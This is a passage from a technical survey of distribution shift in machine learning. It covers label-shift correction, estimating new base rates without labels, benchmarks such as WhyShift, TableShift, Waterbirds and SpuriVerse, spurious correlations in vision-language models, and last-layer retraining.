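1. In the training data, the odds of pneumonia given an X-ray are [p(x|y=1) / p(x|y=0)] × [π / (1 − π)].
2. After the shift, the first factor is the same, because p(x|y) has not changed. The second becomes π′ / (1 − π′).
3. Dividing one expression by the other removes the first factor, which is the part that would be hard to estimate.

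This leaves

new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

For a patient with a shadow, the model predicts pneumonia with probability 0.8, which is odds of 4. The old base rate of 50 percent is odds of 1, and the new rate of 5 percent is odds of 1/19. Multiplying the model's odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old gives corrected odds of 4/19, which is a probability of 4/23, or about 0.17. With more than two labels, the same method multiplies each predicted probability by the ratio of the label's new frequency to its old one, then rescales them to add up to 1.

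Accuracy would not reveal this problem. The uncorrected model is right for 80 percent of patients with pneumonia and 80 percent of those without it, so its accuracy is 80 percent at any base rate. But at the new base rate it diagnoses pneumonia in 23 percent of patients when only 5 percent have it, and a model that labeled every patient healthy would be 95 percent accurate. The corrected probabilities of pneumonia are 17 percent for patients with a shadow and 1.3 percent for the others, and they are still useful for deciding who needs another test.

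The correction also requires the original probabilities to be calibrated, meaning that predictions of 0.8 are right 80 percent of the time. If they were right only half the time, the correct starting odds would be 1 to 1, and the corrected probability would be 5 percent instead of 17.

A single X-ray doesn't show how common pneumonia is this month, so pretraining on more X-rays cannot teach a model the new base rate. Consistent with this, pretraining added almost no robustness when Cohen-Wang and colleagues swapped the class frequencies in ImageNet.

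### Estimating the new base rates without labels

The share of patients for whom the model predicts pneumonia is a poor estimate of the base rate, as the 23 percent above shows. Lipton and colleagues correct it with a confusion matrix, a table of how often a model gives each answer for each true label. The method runs as follows:

1. Measure the confusion matrix C on labelled data held back from training. Here the model predicts pneumonia for 80 percent of patients who have it and 20 percent of those who do not.
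2. Run the model on unlabelled X-rays from the new period and record the share of each prediction. In this case, 23 percent of the predictions are pneumonia.
3. Assume that the rates in C still hold. They do under label shift, because the prediction depends only on x and p(x|y) has not changed. Therefore 0.23 = 0.8π′ + 0.2(1 − π′).
4. Solve for the base rate: π′ = (0.23 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.05.

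For any number of labels, μ = Cπ′, where μ lists the share of predictions for each label, π′ lists the new base rates, and C records how often the model predicts each label given the true one. If C is invertible, then π′ = C⁻¹μ, even if the model is inaccurate or uncalibrated.

The confusion matrix has no inverse if the model cannot tell some of the labels apart. Even when it has one, inverting the matrix can amplify small errors in it, as *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) points out. If the model's true and false positive rates are 80 and 20 percent, an error of one percentage point in the share of positive predictions shifts the estimated base rate by 1.7 points. With rates of 55 and 45 percent, the same error shifts the estimate by 10 points. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes two alternatives. One penalises estimates that move far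 from the old label frequencies, and the other uses maximum likelihood, which can do worse than the confusion matrix if applied naively.

The method also fails if the new data contain a label absent from training, such as a new lung disease, or if p(x|y) changes. Suppose a new scanner makes the model predict pneumonia for 30 percent of healthy patients instead of 20 percent. If the true base rate is 5 percent, the model predicts pneumonia for 32.5 percent of all patients. The formula then gives a base rate of about 21 percent, and nothing in the calculation shows that this is wrong.

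Even without a reliable estimate, a change in the mix of predictions is a useful warning that base rates may have shifted. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested small language models that choose from a fixed list of answers, including on a news-sorting task in which some topics became 10 or 100 times as common as others. A statistical test on batches of 50 predicted labels caught 95 to 99 percent of the base-rate shifts missed by detectors based on the models' confidence or their internal representations of the inputs.

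Monitoring unlabelled inputs or a model's predictions cannot detect a pure concept shift, in which p(y|x) changes but p(x) stays the same. The inputs and the predictions have the same distribution before and after the change.

### How common these shifts are

Liu and colleagues built WhyShift, a benchmark for tabular data, to find out which kinds of shift occur in practice. Its five datasets cover income, house moves, public health insurance, road accidents and taxi rides. The researchers compared 22 learning methods in more than 86,000 configurations, mostly on shifts between places.

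To find the cause of each drop in accuracy, they used a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. It estimates the model's error on inputs that are common before and after the shift, first with the old answers and then with the new ones. The difference between the two estimates is the part of the drop due to the change in p(y|x), and changes in the inputs account for the rest.

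A change in p(y|x) was the main cause in most of the 169 pairs of training and test data with a drop of more than 8 points. The share is 80 percent in the paper's introduction and 87.2 percent in its detailed results. The table shows the seven shifts the researchers examined most closely. R² measures how well a straight line predicts accuracy after the shift from accuracy before it.

| Task and shift | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to changed answers (%) | R² |
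|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi journey time, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100 | 0.51 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89 | 0.19 |
| House moves, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82 | 0.37 |
| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62 | 0.38 |
| Accident severity, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60 | 0.04 |
| Public insurance in New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13 | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older Californians (constructed) | 11.2 | 0 | 0.84 |

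The linear fit is close only in the last two rows, where the shift is mostly a change in the inputs. Effective robustness is measured relative to the fitted line, so it is unreliable for most of the other shifts.

These proportions probably do not carry over to photographs. Liu and colleagues suggest that p(y|x) often changes in tables because important variables are missing, whereas an image or a text usually contains most of what its label depends on. If they are right, this partly explains why pretraining has helped image recognition so much. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, last revised August 2025) expands the study to eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. Changes in p(y|x) were still the most common, and algorithms designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones.

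TableShift, another benchmark, points to base rates instead. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, compared 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no tasks in areas such as medicine, finance and education. The drop for a well-tuned standard model ranged from 1.25 points for predicting income in a new region to 34.49 points for predicting whether pupils at new schools would answer a question correctly. (The researchers kept only tasks with a significant drop, so the benchmark cannot show how often shifts are harmless.)

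The size of the drop correlated with the change in label frequencies at about 0.7, and the four tasks whose label frequencies changed most had the four largest drops. Gardner and colleagues found no clear relation between the drop and their measures of covariate shift or concept shift.

WhyShift and TableShift conflict less than they seem to. If poverty is more common in one state than another and the table has no column for it, both the base rate of public insurance and p(y|x) will differ between the states. WhyShift counts this as a change in p(y|x), while TableShift records a change in label frequencies. Part of TableShift's correlation may also be automatic, since a model that usually gives the more common answer loses accuracy when that answer becomes less common.

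In TableShift, methods designed for label shift did not close the gaps between accuracy before and after the shift, and they often lowered both. This is weak evidence against the base-rate correction, which adjusts to a particular change in base rates. Gardner and colleagues gave the methods no information about the new data, not even unlabelled examples, so the methods had to work for any change.

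### Recent models for tables

The newest tests cover foundation models for tables, such as TabPFN and TabICL. The user supplies labelled rows as a prompt, and the model predicts the labels of new rows without changing its weights. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) point out in *When to Trust a PFN* that in pretraining the labelled rows and the new rows come from the same process, so the models' predictions rest on the assumption that the two match.

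On the seven ordinary tables that Nguyen and colleagues used, a shift lowered accuracy by 83.5 points for types of forest cover, 15.6 points for heart disease, and 2.8 to 4.4 points on three other tables. Accuracy rose on the remaining two. They also tried a version of TabPFN pretrained on tables whose relations change over time, which is close to training directly for concept shift. Every shift that had lowered accuracy before still did so with this version.

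*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* tested nine such models on three TableShift tasks and treats one of them, home-equity loan repayment, as label shift. But the benchmark splits that task by the borrower's estimated risk, which changes the inputs as well as the base rate. The scores are areas under the ROC curve, which measure the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A pure change in base rates does not affect this chance, so a real drop would have to come from something else. The test set from before the shift has only 278 loans, which gives each score a standard error of about 0.03, while the average gaps across all three tasks ranged from 0.003 to 0.060.

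Newer versions have not made local labels unnecessary. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, a 2026 paper, includes results for TabPFN-3.5 in three US states. In Massachusetts, the model scored 83.2 on average and 77.2 for the worst-off group when given labelled rows from that state, but 78.0 and 61.7 when given rows from Arizona. Another TabPFN version scored almost the same as TabPFN-3.5 in both cases. Labels from another state are not always worse, however. In Michigan, rows from Massachusetts worked slightly better than local ones.

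### When people disagree about the label

In the hospital example, each definition gives a correct answer. For some tasks, people who see the same input at the same time disagree about the answer. One reader may find a comment toxic while another finds it merely blunt. A request without "please" may be normal in one office and rude in the next. Labels for photographs of household objects can have a similar problem if people in different countries disagree about what counts as a stove.

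Suppose 30 percent of people in one community and 80 percent in another consider a certain comment toxic. If 90 percent of the people who label the training data come from the first community and the rest from the second, 35 percent of the labels for that comment will be "toxic", and a model that follows the majority will call it acceptable. In the second community, 80 percent of people will disagree with the model. This is concept shift, even though the comment and people's opinions of it have stayed the same.

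Recruiting equal numbers from both communities does not solve the problem. The share of "toxic" labels becomes 55 percent, so at least 45 percent of people would disagree with any single answer given to everyone. If the input identifies the community, the model can answer "acceptable" for the first and "toxic" for the second, and the average disagreement falls to 25 percent. The remaining disagreement is within each community, and only information about individual people could reduce it.

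The right answer can also change over time as the context changes. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a negative word that becomes slang for something positive.

Disagreement over labels also makes measured gaps harder to interpret. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, Nguyen and colleagues report a drop of 7.4 points. The drop could come from models misreading the new comments or from labellers applying a different standard. Collecting several labels for each comment, with some information about who gave them, would help to tell these causes apart.

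Some disagreement between annotators is error, such as when a tired annotator misses an insult. Collecting more labels and taking the majority view is a sensible remedy for that. When annotators genuinely disagree, the majority view hides the disagreement, and a more informative model would predict, for example, that 55 percent of readers would find a comment toxic. The website still has to keep or remove the comment, and whose judgement should count is a policy decision that more training data cannot settle.

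## Spurious correlations and worst-group errors

People rarely disagree about whether a photograph shows a duck or a sparrow, so disputed labels explain few errors on birds. A model can still fail on such photographs if it has learned to judge a bird by its surroundings. The standard test for this is Waterbirds, which *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) introduced. Its images combine birds from one collection of photographs with backgrounds from another, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The training set has four groups:

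| Number of images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

(Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, list the same four sizes with land and water swapped.)

A model that used only the background would correctly classify 4,555 of the 4,795 images, or 95 percent. It would misclassify every waterbird on land, so its worst-group accuracy would be zero. A model that correctly classified 90 percent of the birds in every group would have lower average accuracy but would be far more useful on new backgrounds.

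### How a model comes to rely on the background

Yang and colleagues treat an image as a set of core features, which reflect the label itself, plus attributes such as the background. Bayes' rule then separates what each contributes. If the bird's appearance and the background are independent for each type of bird, the odds that an image shows a waterbird are

[p(appearance | waterbird) / p(appearance | landbird)] × [p / p] × [p(waterbird) / p(landbird)]

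For a bird on land, the calculation runs as follows:

1. About 5 percent of waterbirds and 95 percent of landbirds are on land, so the second factor is about 1/19.
2. There are 1,113 waterbirds and 3,682 landbirds, so the third factor is about 0.30.
3. The product of these two factors is about 1/62, which is also the ratio of waterbirds to landbirds among images with a land background.

The model therefore classifies a waterbird on land correctly only if the bird's appearance favours "waterbird" by more than 62 to 1. At 20 to 1, the model assigns "waterbird" a probability of only 24 percent. A landbird on water is easier to classify, because its appearance has to favour "landbird" by only about 6 to 1.

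Using the background this way is the best policy on the training distribution, but it is a mistake when the background no longer depends on the bird. The second factor should then be 1, which would give the same waterbird on land a probability of 86 percent. Better pretraining can make the first factor more decisive, which may be why some pretrained models do much better than others on Waterbirds. It does not change the other two factors, which come from the task data.

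UrbanCars, a set of composite images, adds a second misleading clue. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickups. Each image also has an urban or country background and an urban or country object, such as a traffic light or a cow, which makes eight groups. In the training data, the background and the object usually both match the car.

In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), an image network trained on UrbanCars in the ordinary way scored 98.5 percent on images like those in training and 20.0 percent on the worst group. Accuracy fell by 8.3 points when only the background conflicted with the car, by 10.1 when only the co-occurring object did, and by 61.4 when both did. When only one clue conflicts, the other still points to the right answer, so a test that varies one clue at a time can miss most of the problem. Replacing only the background changed the network's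 answer for 22.9 percent of images, which is more direct evidence that it relied on the background.

### Correlations from the task data and from the web

In zero-shot use, any shortcut must come from the pretraining data. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) includes a test of zero-shot CLIP on Waterbirds:

| CLIP's accuracy (%) | Land background | Water background |
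|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 99.1 | 90.5 |
| Waterbirds | 70.1 | 88.3 |

The pattern most likely comes from the web, where most photographs of ducks also show water. But some of the errors on waterbirds may be due to labelling mistakes in the dataset. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) points out that three of the species labelled as waterbirds are landbirds, so the test counts an error when CLIP correctly calls one of them a landbird.

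Researchers can isolate the effect of task data by training only a new final layer on CLIP's frozen features. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) sorts the images in each ImageNet category by how strongly spurious cues appear, then compares accuracy on the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked images. Training a final layer on ImageNet significantly lowered CLIP's effective robustness on this test. Because the features did not change, the loss must have come from how the new layer used them.

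Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, reached a similar result with CLIP models of several sizes. Classification by caption was more robust to spurious correlations than a final layer trained on image features. (Captions had other weaknesses. For example, "crane" can mean a bird or a machine.)

Their medical example shows how large the effect of task data can be. They trained a final layer to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, on features from a CLIP model for skin images. The layer learned to treat a red tint as evidence against melanoma. When they added red to the test images, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5 to 59.9 percent, while accuracy on other images rose from 68.1 to 82.8 percent. They trained a second layer after adding random variation to the features along the direction that represented redness. Adding red to the test images lowered this layer's accuracy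 on melanomas by only about 5 points.

This remedy worked because the researchers had identified the spurious feature. Kirichenko and colleagues mention an earlier case in which pneumonia detectors relied on metal markers that differed between hospitals.

### Scale and worst-group accuracy in 194 models

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested whether larger models or larger pretraining datasets reduce the errors that such shortcuts cause. It compared 194 public models from 16 families, all used zero-shot. The models had between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters, and their 24 pretraining datasets ranged from 13 million to 12.8 billion examples.

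The study measured ordinary accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on CelebA, where gender is the only misleading clue, and on UrbanCars, which has two such clues. Its UrbanCars captions named types of car, such as "sedan" or "jeep", because the words "urban" and "country" would also have described the backgrounds.

The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they have no consistent relation.

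| Correlation with | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of pretraining data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

On UrbanCars, the number of parameters barely predicted worst-group accuracy, while the amount of data had some predictive value. The contrast was slightly weaker with 80 general-purpose caption templates, which gave correlations of 0.19 for parameters and 0.49 for data.

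ImageNet accuracy did not reliably predict worst-group accuracy either. Three models that scored between 83.0 and 85.0 percent on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 31.2, 73.6 and 86.4 percent on UrbanCars.

Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at exploiting context. Model size had a correlation of 0.52 with accuracy on images where both contextual clues matched the car, but only 0.16 on images where both conflicted with it. Data size correlated with accuracy about equally in the two cases, at 0.53 and 0.54.

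All these correlations are confounded, as the researchers acknowledge. Larger models also tend to be newer, use finer image patches and have better training data, so correlations across the 194 models cannot separate the effects of these factors.

The cleanest evidence on model size comes from 11 sets of models, where the models within each set differed only in the size of the image network. Across all 26 pairs within these sets, the larger model scored on average 2.6 points higher than the smaller one on ImageNet, but 0.6 points lower on CelebA and 4.2 lower on UrbanCars.

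This is weak evidence that size does harm. On UrbanCars, the larger model did better in 12 pairs and worse in 13, and many pairs share a model, so they are not independent. The average loss comes entirely from two related families, SigLIP and SigLIP 2. Without their nine pairs, the larger models gained about 1.5 points on average. Even within these families, accuracy did not fall steadily with size. In one set, worst-group accuracy fell from 78.4 to 38.4 percent at the second size, then rose to 73.6 percent at the third. The matched comparisons support the more modest conclusion that a larger model of the same kind does not reliably protect against these shortcuts.

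The evidence on data quality is harder to interpret. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated dataset, averaged 78.7 percent on UrbanCars, while those trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, an uncurated dataset of similar size, averaged 54.1 percent. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this gap of about 25 points to curation alone. But the averages cover different model families, so model design could explain some or all of the gap. DFNDR-2B also differs from an ordinary filtered dataset because its makers added a step they call dataset reinforcement.

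Other pairs of datasets do not show the same advantage. DataComp-1B and CommonPool-1B have the same source and nominal size, but only DataComp-1B is filtered. Models trained on the two datasets tied at 62.0 percent on UrbanCars, although those trained on DataComp-1B scored 81.1 percent on CelebA, against 52.7 for CommonPool-1B. Among datasets of 400 million examples, models trained on the curated MetaCLIP-400M averaged 47.5 percent on UrbanCars, while those trained on the loosely filtered LAION-400M averaged 60.3. These averages also mix model designs, but they make it unlikely that curation generally adds 25 points.

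Results on UrbanCars also depend heavily on the test procedure. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a worst-group accuracy of 87.2 percent for one of OpenAI's CLIP models, while models trained on OpenAI's data averaged 48.7 percent in the 194-model study. The choice of model and the wording of the captions may explain much of this difference.

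### CounterAnimal and what its gaps measure

Waterbirds and UrbanCars use composite images, which may look unnatural. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced CounterAnimal, a dataset of real photographs covering 45 kinds of animal. For each kind, one set of photographs shows the animal against a typical background, such as a polar bear on snow, and a second set shows it against a less common one, such as dirt. CLIP models do worse on the second set, apparently because they rely on the background.

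Rubinstein and colleagues tested this explanation by cutting out the animals, placing them on plain grey and enlarging them to fill the frame. If backgrounds caused the whole gap, the gap should have disappeared. For one CLIP model, it fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points. More than half of the original gap therefore seems to come from something else, such as the animals in the second set being harder to recognise.

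AlphaCLIP, which also takes the animal's outline as input, reduced the gap only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This is weaker evidence because AlphaCLIP still receives the original background and may use it.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, raised a similar objection after examining individual errors. Their method works in four steps:

1. Divide the image into groups of similar patches.
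2. Hide one group at a time from CLIP.
3. Measure how much the match between the image and the predicted caption weakens. A large drop means that the hidden group was important to the prediction.
4. Compare the important regions with the outline of the animal. If they lie mainly outside it, count the error as background-driven.

A smaller CLIP model misclassified 32.1 percent of the typical photographs and 46.6 percent of the unusual ones. Only 6.23 percent of its errors on the typical photographs and 7.26 percent of those on the unusual ones were background-driven. Such errors affected about 2.0 percent of all the typical photographs and 3.4 percent of all the unusual ones, so they account for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rates. In most errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

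This method probably underestimates the effect of backgrounds. If a jaguar and a cheetah look almost equally likely, a little background evidence can decide the answer, even though most of the evidence for either is in the animal. Rubinstein and colleagues' result allows for such cases, since it leaves about 6.5 points for the background. Neither study supports treating the whole CounterAnimal gap as a measure of reliance on backgrounds.

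Agarwal and colleagues built a more controlled test, COVAR, by using an image editor to place objects from 33 ImageNet categories in 20 different settings. Their CLIP model scored an average of 23.8 points lower on these images than on the original photographs, with drops ranging from almost nothing in some categories to more than 50 points in others. Flaws introduced by the editing may also make the images harder to classify, but the share of errors driven by the background rose too, to 15.6 percent.

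COVAR also compares three CLIP models of increasing size, all trained on the same two billion captioned images. Their background-driven shares were 16.9, 16.4 and 17.8 percent, and their accuracy rose only from 59.7 to 61.6 percent. Making the object smaller roughly doubled these shares.

### SpuriVerse and its selection effect

Newer vision-language models, such as GPT-4o, answer questions about an image in words. In principle, they could use general knowledge to disregard a misleading clue. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee et al., 2025) tested this with 124 spurious correlations taken from existing question sets. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in visible sunshine, and the model answers that it is raining.

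They built the test in five steps:

1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images and kept the 11,225 that it got wrong.
2. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to spurious correlations, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases.
3. For each case, GPT-4o described one scene with the misleading clue and one without it. The correct answer was the same for both.
4. An image generator made ten pictures of each scene.
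5. The researchers kept a case if the clue lowered accuracy by at least 30 points for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max.

They then tested 15 models on the 124 original questions, on the generated images with the clue, and on ordinary questions drawn at random from the same sources. The table gives five of the results.

| Accuracy (%) | Original questions | Generated images with the clue | Ordinary questions |
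|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 37.9 | 42.6 | 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.9 | 42.4 | 77.6 |
| o4-mini | 33.1 | 51.5 | 82.0 |
| o3 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 47.0 | 82.7 |

No model scored above 37.9 percent on the original questions, while random guessing would score 40.7 percent. The 90-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model scored 31.5 percent, lower than the 11-billion-parameter version.

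These scores look worse than they are because the researchers chose only original questions that GPT-4o had already got wrong. It would have scored zero on them if it had repeated its answers, so comparing it with other models on these questions is unfair to GPT-4o. Its score rose by about 32 points on the generated images, more than any other model's, as one would expect if bad luck had contributed to some of its original errors.

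The selection affects the other models less directly. A model whose mistakes were unrelated to GPT-4o's would do about as well on these questions as on ordinary ones. The low scores show that the models share mistakes, and scores below chance suggest that they tend to choose the same wrong answers. A shared spurious correlation would explain this, but unclear photographs could also contribute. The ordinary questions were not matched for difficulty, so the difference of 35 to 67 points between the two sets overstates the effect of the clues.

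The test also doesn't measure how common such errors are. The 124 cases are about 0.2 percent of the original questions, but the true share could be considerably higher because the researchers discarded any case they could not confirm.

Instructions helped somewhat. Telling GPT-4o to describe possible misleading features before answering raised its score on the original questions from 16.1 to 41.9 percent, while asking it only to reason step by step raised it to 25.0 percent.

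Fine-tuning helped much more. Yang, Lee and colleagues trained two models on generated images in which the clue pointed to the wrong answer, then tested them on correlations not used in training.

| Accuracy (%) | Original questions on new correlations | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before | 35.2 | 81.2 |
| After training on misleading images | 78.4 | 67.2 |
| After training on a mixture with ordinary questions | 64.8 | 74.5 |
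| Llama-3.2-11B, before | 41.6 | 73.4 |
| After training on misleading images | 80.0 | 56.8 |
| After training on a mixture with ordinary questions | 71.2 | 64.7 |

The researchers conclude that models can learn a general skill of ignoring shortcuts, and that this lowers their accuracy on ordinary questions because shortcuts usually help there. A simpler possibility is that the models learned to avoid tempting answers, because the most tempting answer was wrong in every misleading training image. This would also raise scores on new correlations and lower them on ordinary questions, where the tempting answer is usually right. The results don't rule out either explanation. In both cases, the models learned something that carried over to clues that were absent from fine-tuning.

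### A test that includes a 2026 model

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, consider Waterbirds and CelebA too easy for current vision-language models used zero-shot. Their test looks for the clue that most affects a model's accuracy on each object. GPT-4 suggests up to 32 things that often appear with the object, such as a road for a fire hydrant. An object detector then ranks photographs by how clearly each thing appears. The test compares the model's accuracy on photographs at the two ends of each ranking and keeps the clue with the largest gap.

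A revised version of the paper tests Qwen3.5-9B, released in February 2026. On three collections of photographs, the model recognised objects 97 to 98 percent of the time when the usual clue was present. Its accuracy was 9.7, 10.5 and 13.8 percentage points lower when the clue was absent. The clue also made the model more likely to report objects that were not there. On one collection, it did so for 6.8 percent of photographs with the clue and 0.3 percent of those without it.

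Selecting the largest of many gaps exaggerates the effect. Suppose accuracy is 90 percent and each end of the ranking has 50 photographs. The gap for a clue with no effect would have a standard error of 6 points, and the largest of ten such gaps would average about 9 points if the gaps were independent. Hosseini and colleagues compared their gaps with a random baseline and found evidence of a real effect, but the typical effect is probably smaller than the reported figures. They also warn against using the results to compare models directly.

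### Last-layer retraining

A model that relies on a shortcut may still be able to recognise the right feature. Kirichenko and colleagues showed this by replacing the backgrounds in Waterbirds with plain grey. They trained several ImageNet-pretrained networks on different versions of the data and measured worst-group accuracy.

| Training images | Test with backgrounds (%) | Test on grey (%) |
|---|---|---|
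| Half on the matching background | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95 percent on the matching background | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| All on the matching background | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The third network's fine-tuning data contained no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, and its worst-group accuracy on images with backgrounds was only 38.4 percent. Against a grey background, it classified birds almost as well as the network trained on balanced data. Its features could distinguish the birds, but its final layer gave too much weight to the background.

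Kirichenko and colleagues used this finding to design a remedy, which they call Deep Feature Reweighting. It retrains only the final layer:

1. Train the network on the original data in the usual way. For each image x, it computes a list of features h(x), and its final layer turns them into a probability, σ(w·h(x) + b), where σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1.
2. Freeze everything except the final weights w and the constant b, so that h(x) can no longer change.
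3. Take labelled images that the network has not trained on and select equal numbers from each group. In Waterbirds, half of the birds of each type are then on land and half on water.
4. Fit new values of w and b to these images with logistic regression.

In the selected images, the background no longer indicates the type of bird, and the two types are equally common, so both factors that worked against waterbirds on land are now 1. The new final layer therefore has to rely on features of the birds themselves.

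In SubpopBench, Yang and colleagues found that last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 69.1 to 89.0 percent. Last-layer retraining cannot create new features, so the network must already have had the information needed for the 20-point gain. Group DRO, which takes more compute, trains the whole network to minimise the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. In published results that Rubinstein and colleagues collected, group DRO reached 89.9 percent on Waterbirds, compared with 91.8 percent for last-layer retraining.

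Pretraining on ImageNet could have supplied the useful features, since ImageNet includes many birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch, using images with two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which are easy to tell apart, and the bottom half showed the object to be classified. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, the networks used only the digit and scored zero on the worst group. A new final layer could still recover much of the information about the bottom half when it showed other digits or clothing, but much less when it showed cars and trucks, which are harder to recognise. A network may therefore fail to learn a difficult feature if an easy one is enough to predict every training label.

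Last-layer retraining also requires someone to know the shortcut and label the groups, as *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) notes. Edited photographs, like those Cohen-Wang and colleagues made from CelebA, avoid this requirement, but most tasks do not allow such precise edits. Equal group sizes are not always enough either. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* reports that the method's worst-group accuracy fell substantially on coloured digits when the mix of images within a group changed.

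Finding an unknown shortcut automatically is harder but sometimes possible. *Peel, Don't Whack* reports that on UrbanCars, several methods given no group information reached worst-group accuracies of only 23 to 32 percent. ShortcutProbe, which used only the class labels of a validation set, reached 88.5 percent, and the paper's own method reached 94.1 percent using a hand-written list. Yang and colleagues found that developers can also choose among trained models without group labels, and that picking the one with the best accuracy on its worst class worked surprisingly well.

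Changing the final layer may not be enough to correct for correlations learned from the web. Hosseini and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the image features of a vision-language model, using training sets of different sizes and compositions. Nearly every object remained harder to recognise without its usual clue, though how much harder varied. In these models, the image features themselves seem to depend partly on the clue, so a remedy would have to change the features as well as the final layer.

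## Groups that never appear in the training data

Last-layer retraining needs labelled examples from every group. The rarest group in Waterbirds has 56, but many real groups have none. For example, a collection of animal photographs may include no cats in snow, and a speech dataset may include no speakers from a particular region. Attribute generalization means performing well on groups with an attribute that was absent from the reference data.

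Yang and colleagues treat the absence of a group from the training data as one of four basic subpopulation shifts, and consider it harder and more common in practice than the other three. *Contextures* (2025) defines subpopulation shift more narrowly, as involving only inputs that the training data could have contained, so a missing group would not count.

### Where a missing group affects the prediction

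The previous section used Bayes' rule to compare two labels. Yang and colleagues write the same idea as the probability of a single label y, given an image's core features x_core and its attributes a:

p(y|x) = [p(x_core|y) / p(x_core)] × [p(a|y, x_core) / p(a|x_core)] × p(y)

The first term measures how strongly the core features, such as the shape of a cat, indicate the label. The second measures how much the attribute adds to that evidence, and the third is the label's base rate. The framework assumes that the first term is the same in training and use, so each shift changes one of the other two.

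| Shift | Term affected | What happens in training |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Attribute | An attribute is much more common with one label than in general |
| Attribute imbalance | Attribute | Some attributes are much rarer than others |
| Class imbalance | Class | Some labels are much rarer than others |
| Attribute generalization | Attribute | p(a∣y, x_core) is zero for some attribute |

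The formula explains attribute imbalance less well than the other cases. If night-time photographs are equally rare for every label, the numerator and denominator of the attribute term are equally small, so their ratio is 1. Any extra errors on night-time photographs must then come from the model having too few examples to learn what things look like in the dark.

### Why reweighting cannot help

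Suppose a classifier for cats and dogs has these training images:

| Number of images | Grass | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 900 | 100 |
| Cats | 1,000 | 0 |

Reweighting multiplies each group's loss by a weight w, usually larger for smaller groups:

L = Σ over groups g of [w_g × Σ over images i in g of loss_i]

One way to make the four groups count equally is to weight each by 500 divided by its size. That gives 0.56 for dogs on grass, 5 for dogs in snow and 0.5 for cats on grass. For cats in snow, the weight would be 500/0, which is undefined. No other weight would help, because the inner sum has no images in it and adds nothing to the loss. Resampling also fails, since there are no images to copy. Group DRO uses each group's loss, which cannot be measured for an empty group.

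Balancing the other three groups may even do harm. It raises the share of dogs in snow from 5 percent of the training weight to a third, which could strengthen the model's association of snow with dogs. For a cat in snow, the attribute term is zero, so a model that followed the training frequencies exactly would never predict "cat", even if the animal clearly looked like one.

If the training data contained no snow, the attribute term would be 0/0. The data would then provide no evidence linking snow to either label, and the prediction would depend on whether what the model had learned about cats generalised to the new background. A missing combination can therefore be worse than an attribute that is missing entirely.

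### Results from SubpopBench

In SubpopBench, Yang and colleagues tested 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. For each algorithm on each dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, picked the best on validation data, and retrained with three random seeds. They trained more than 10,000 models in total.

One experiment separated a network's features from its final classifier and balanced the training data for each in turn. The table shows the average change in worst-group accuracy compared with standard training.

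| Change (points) | Balancing for the features | Balancing for the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
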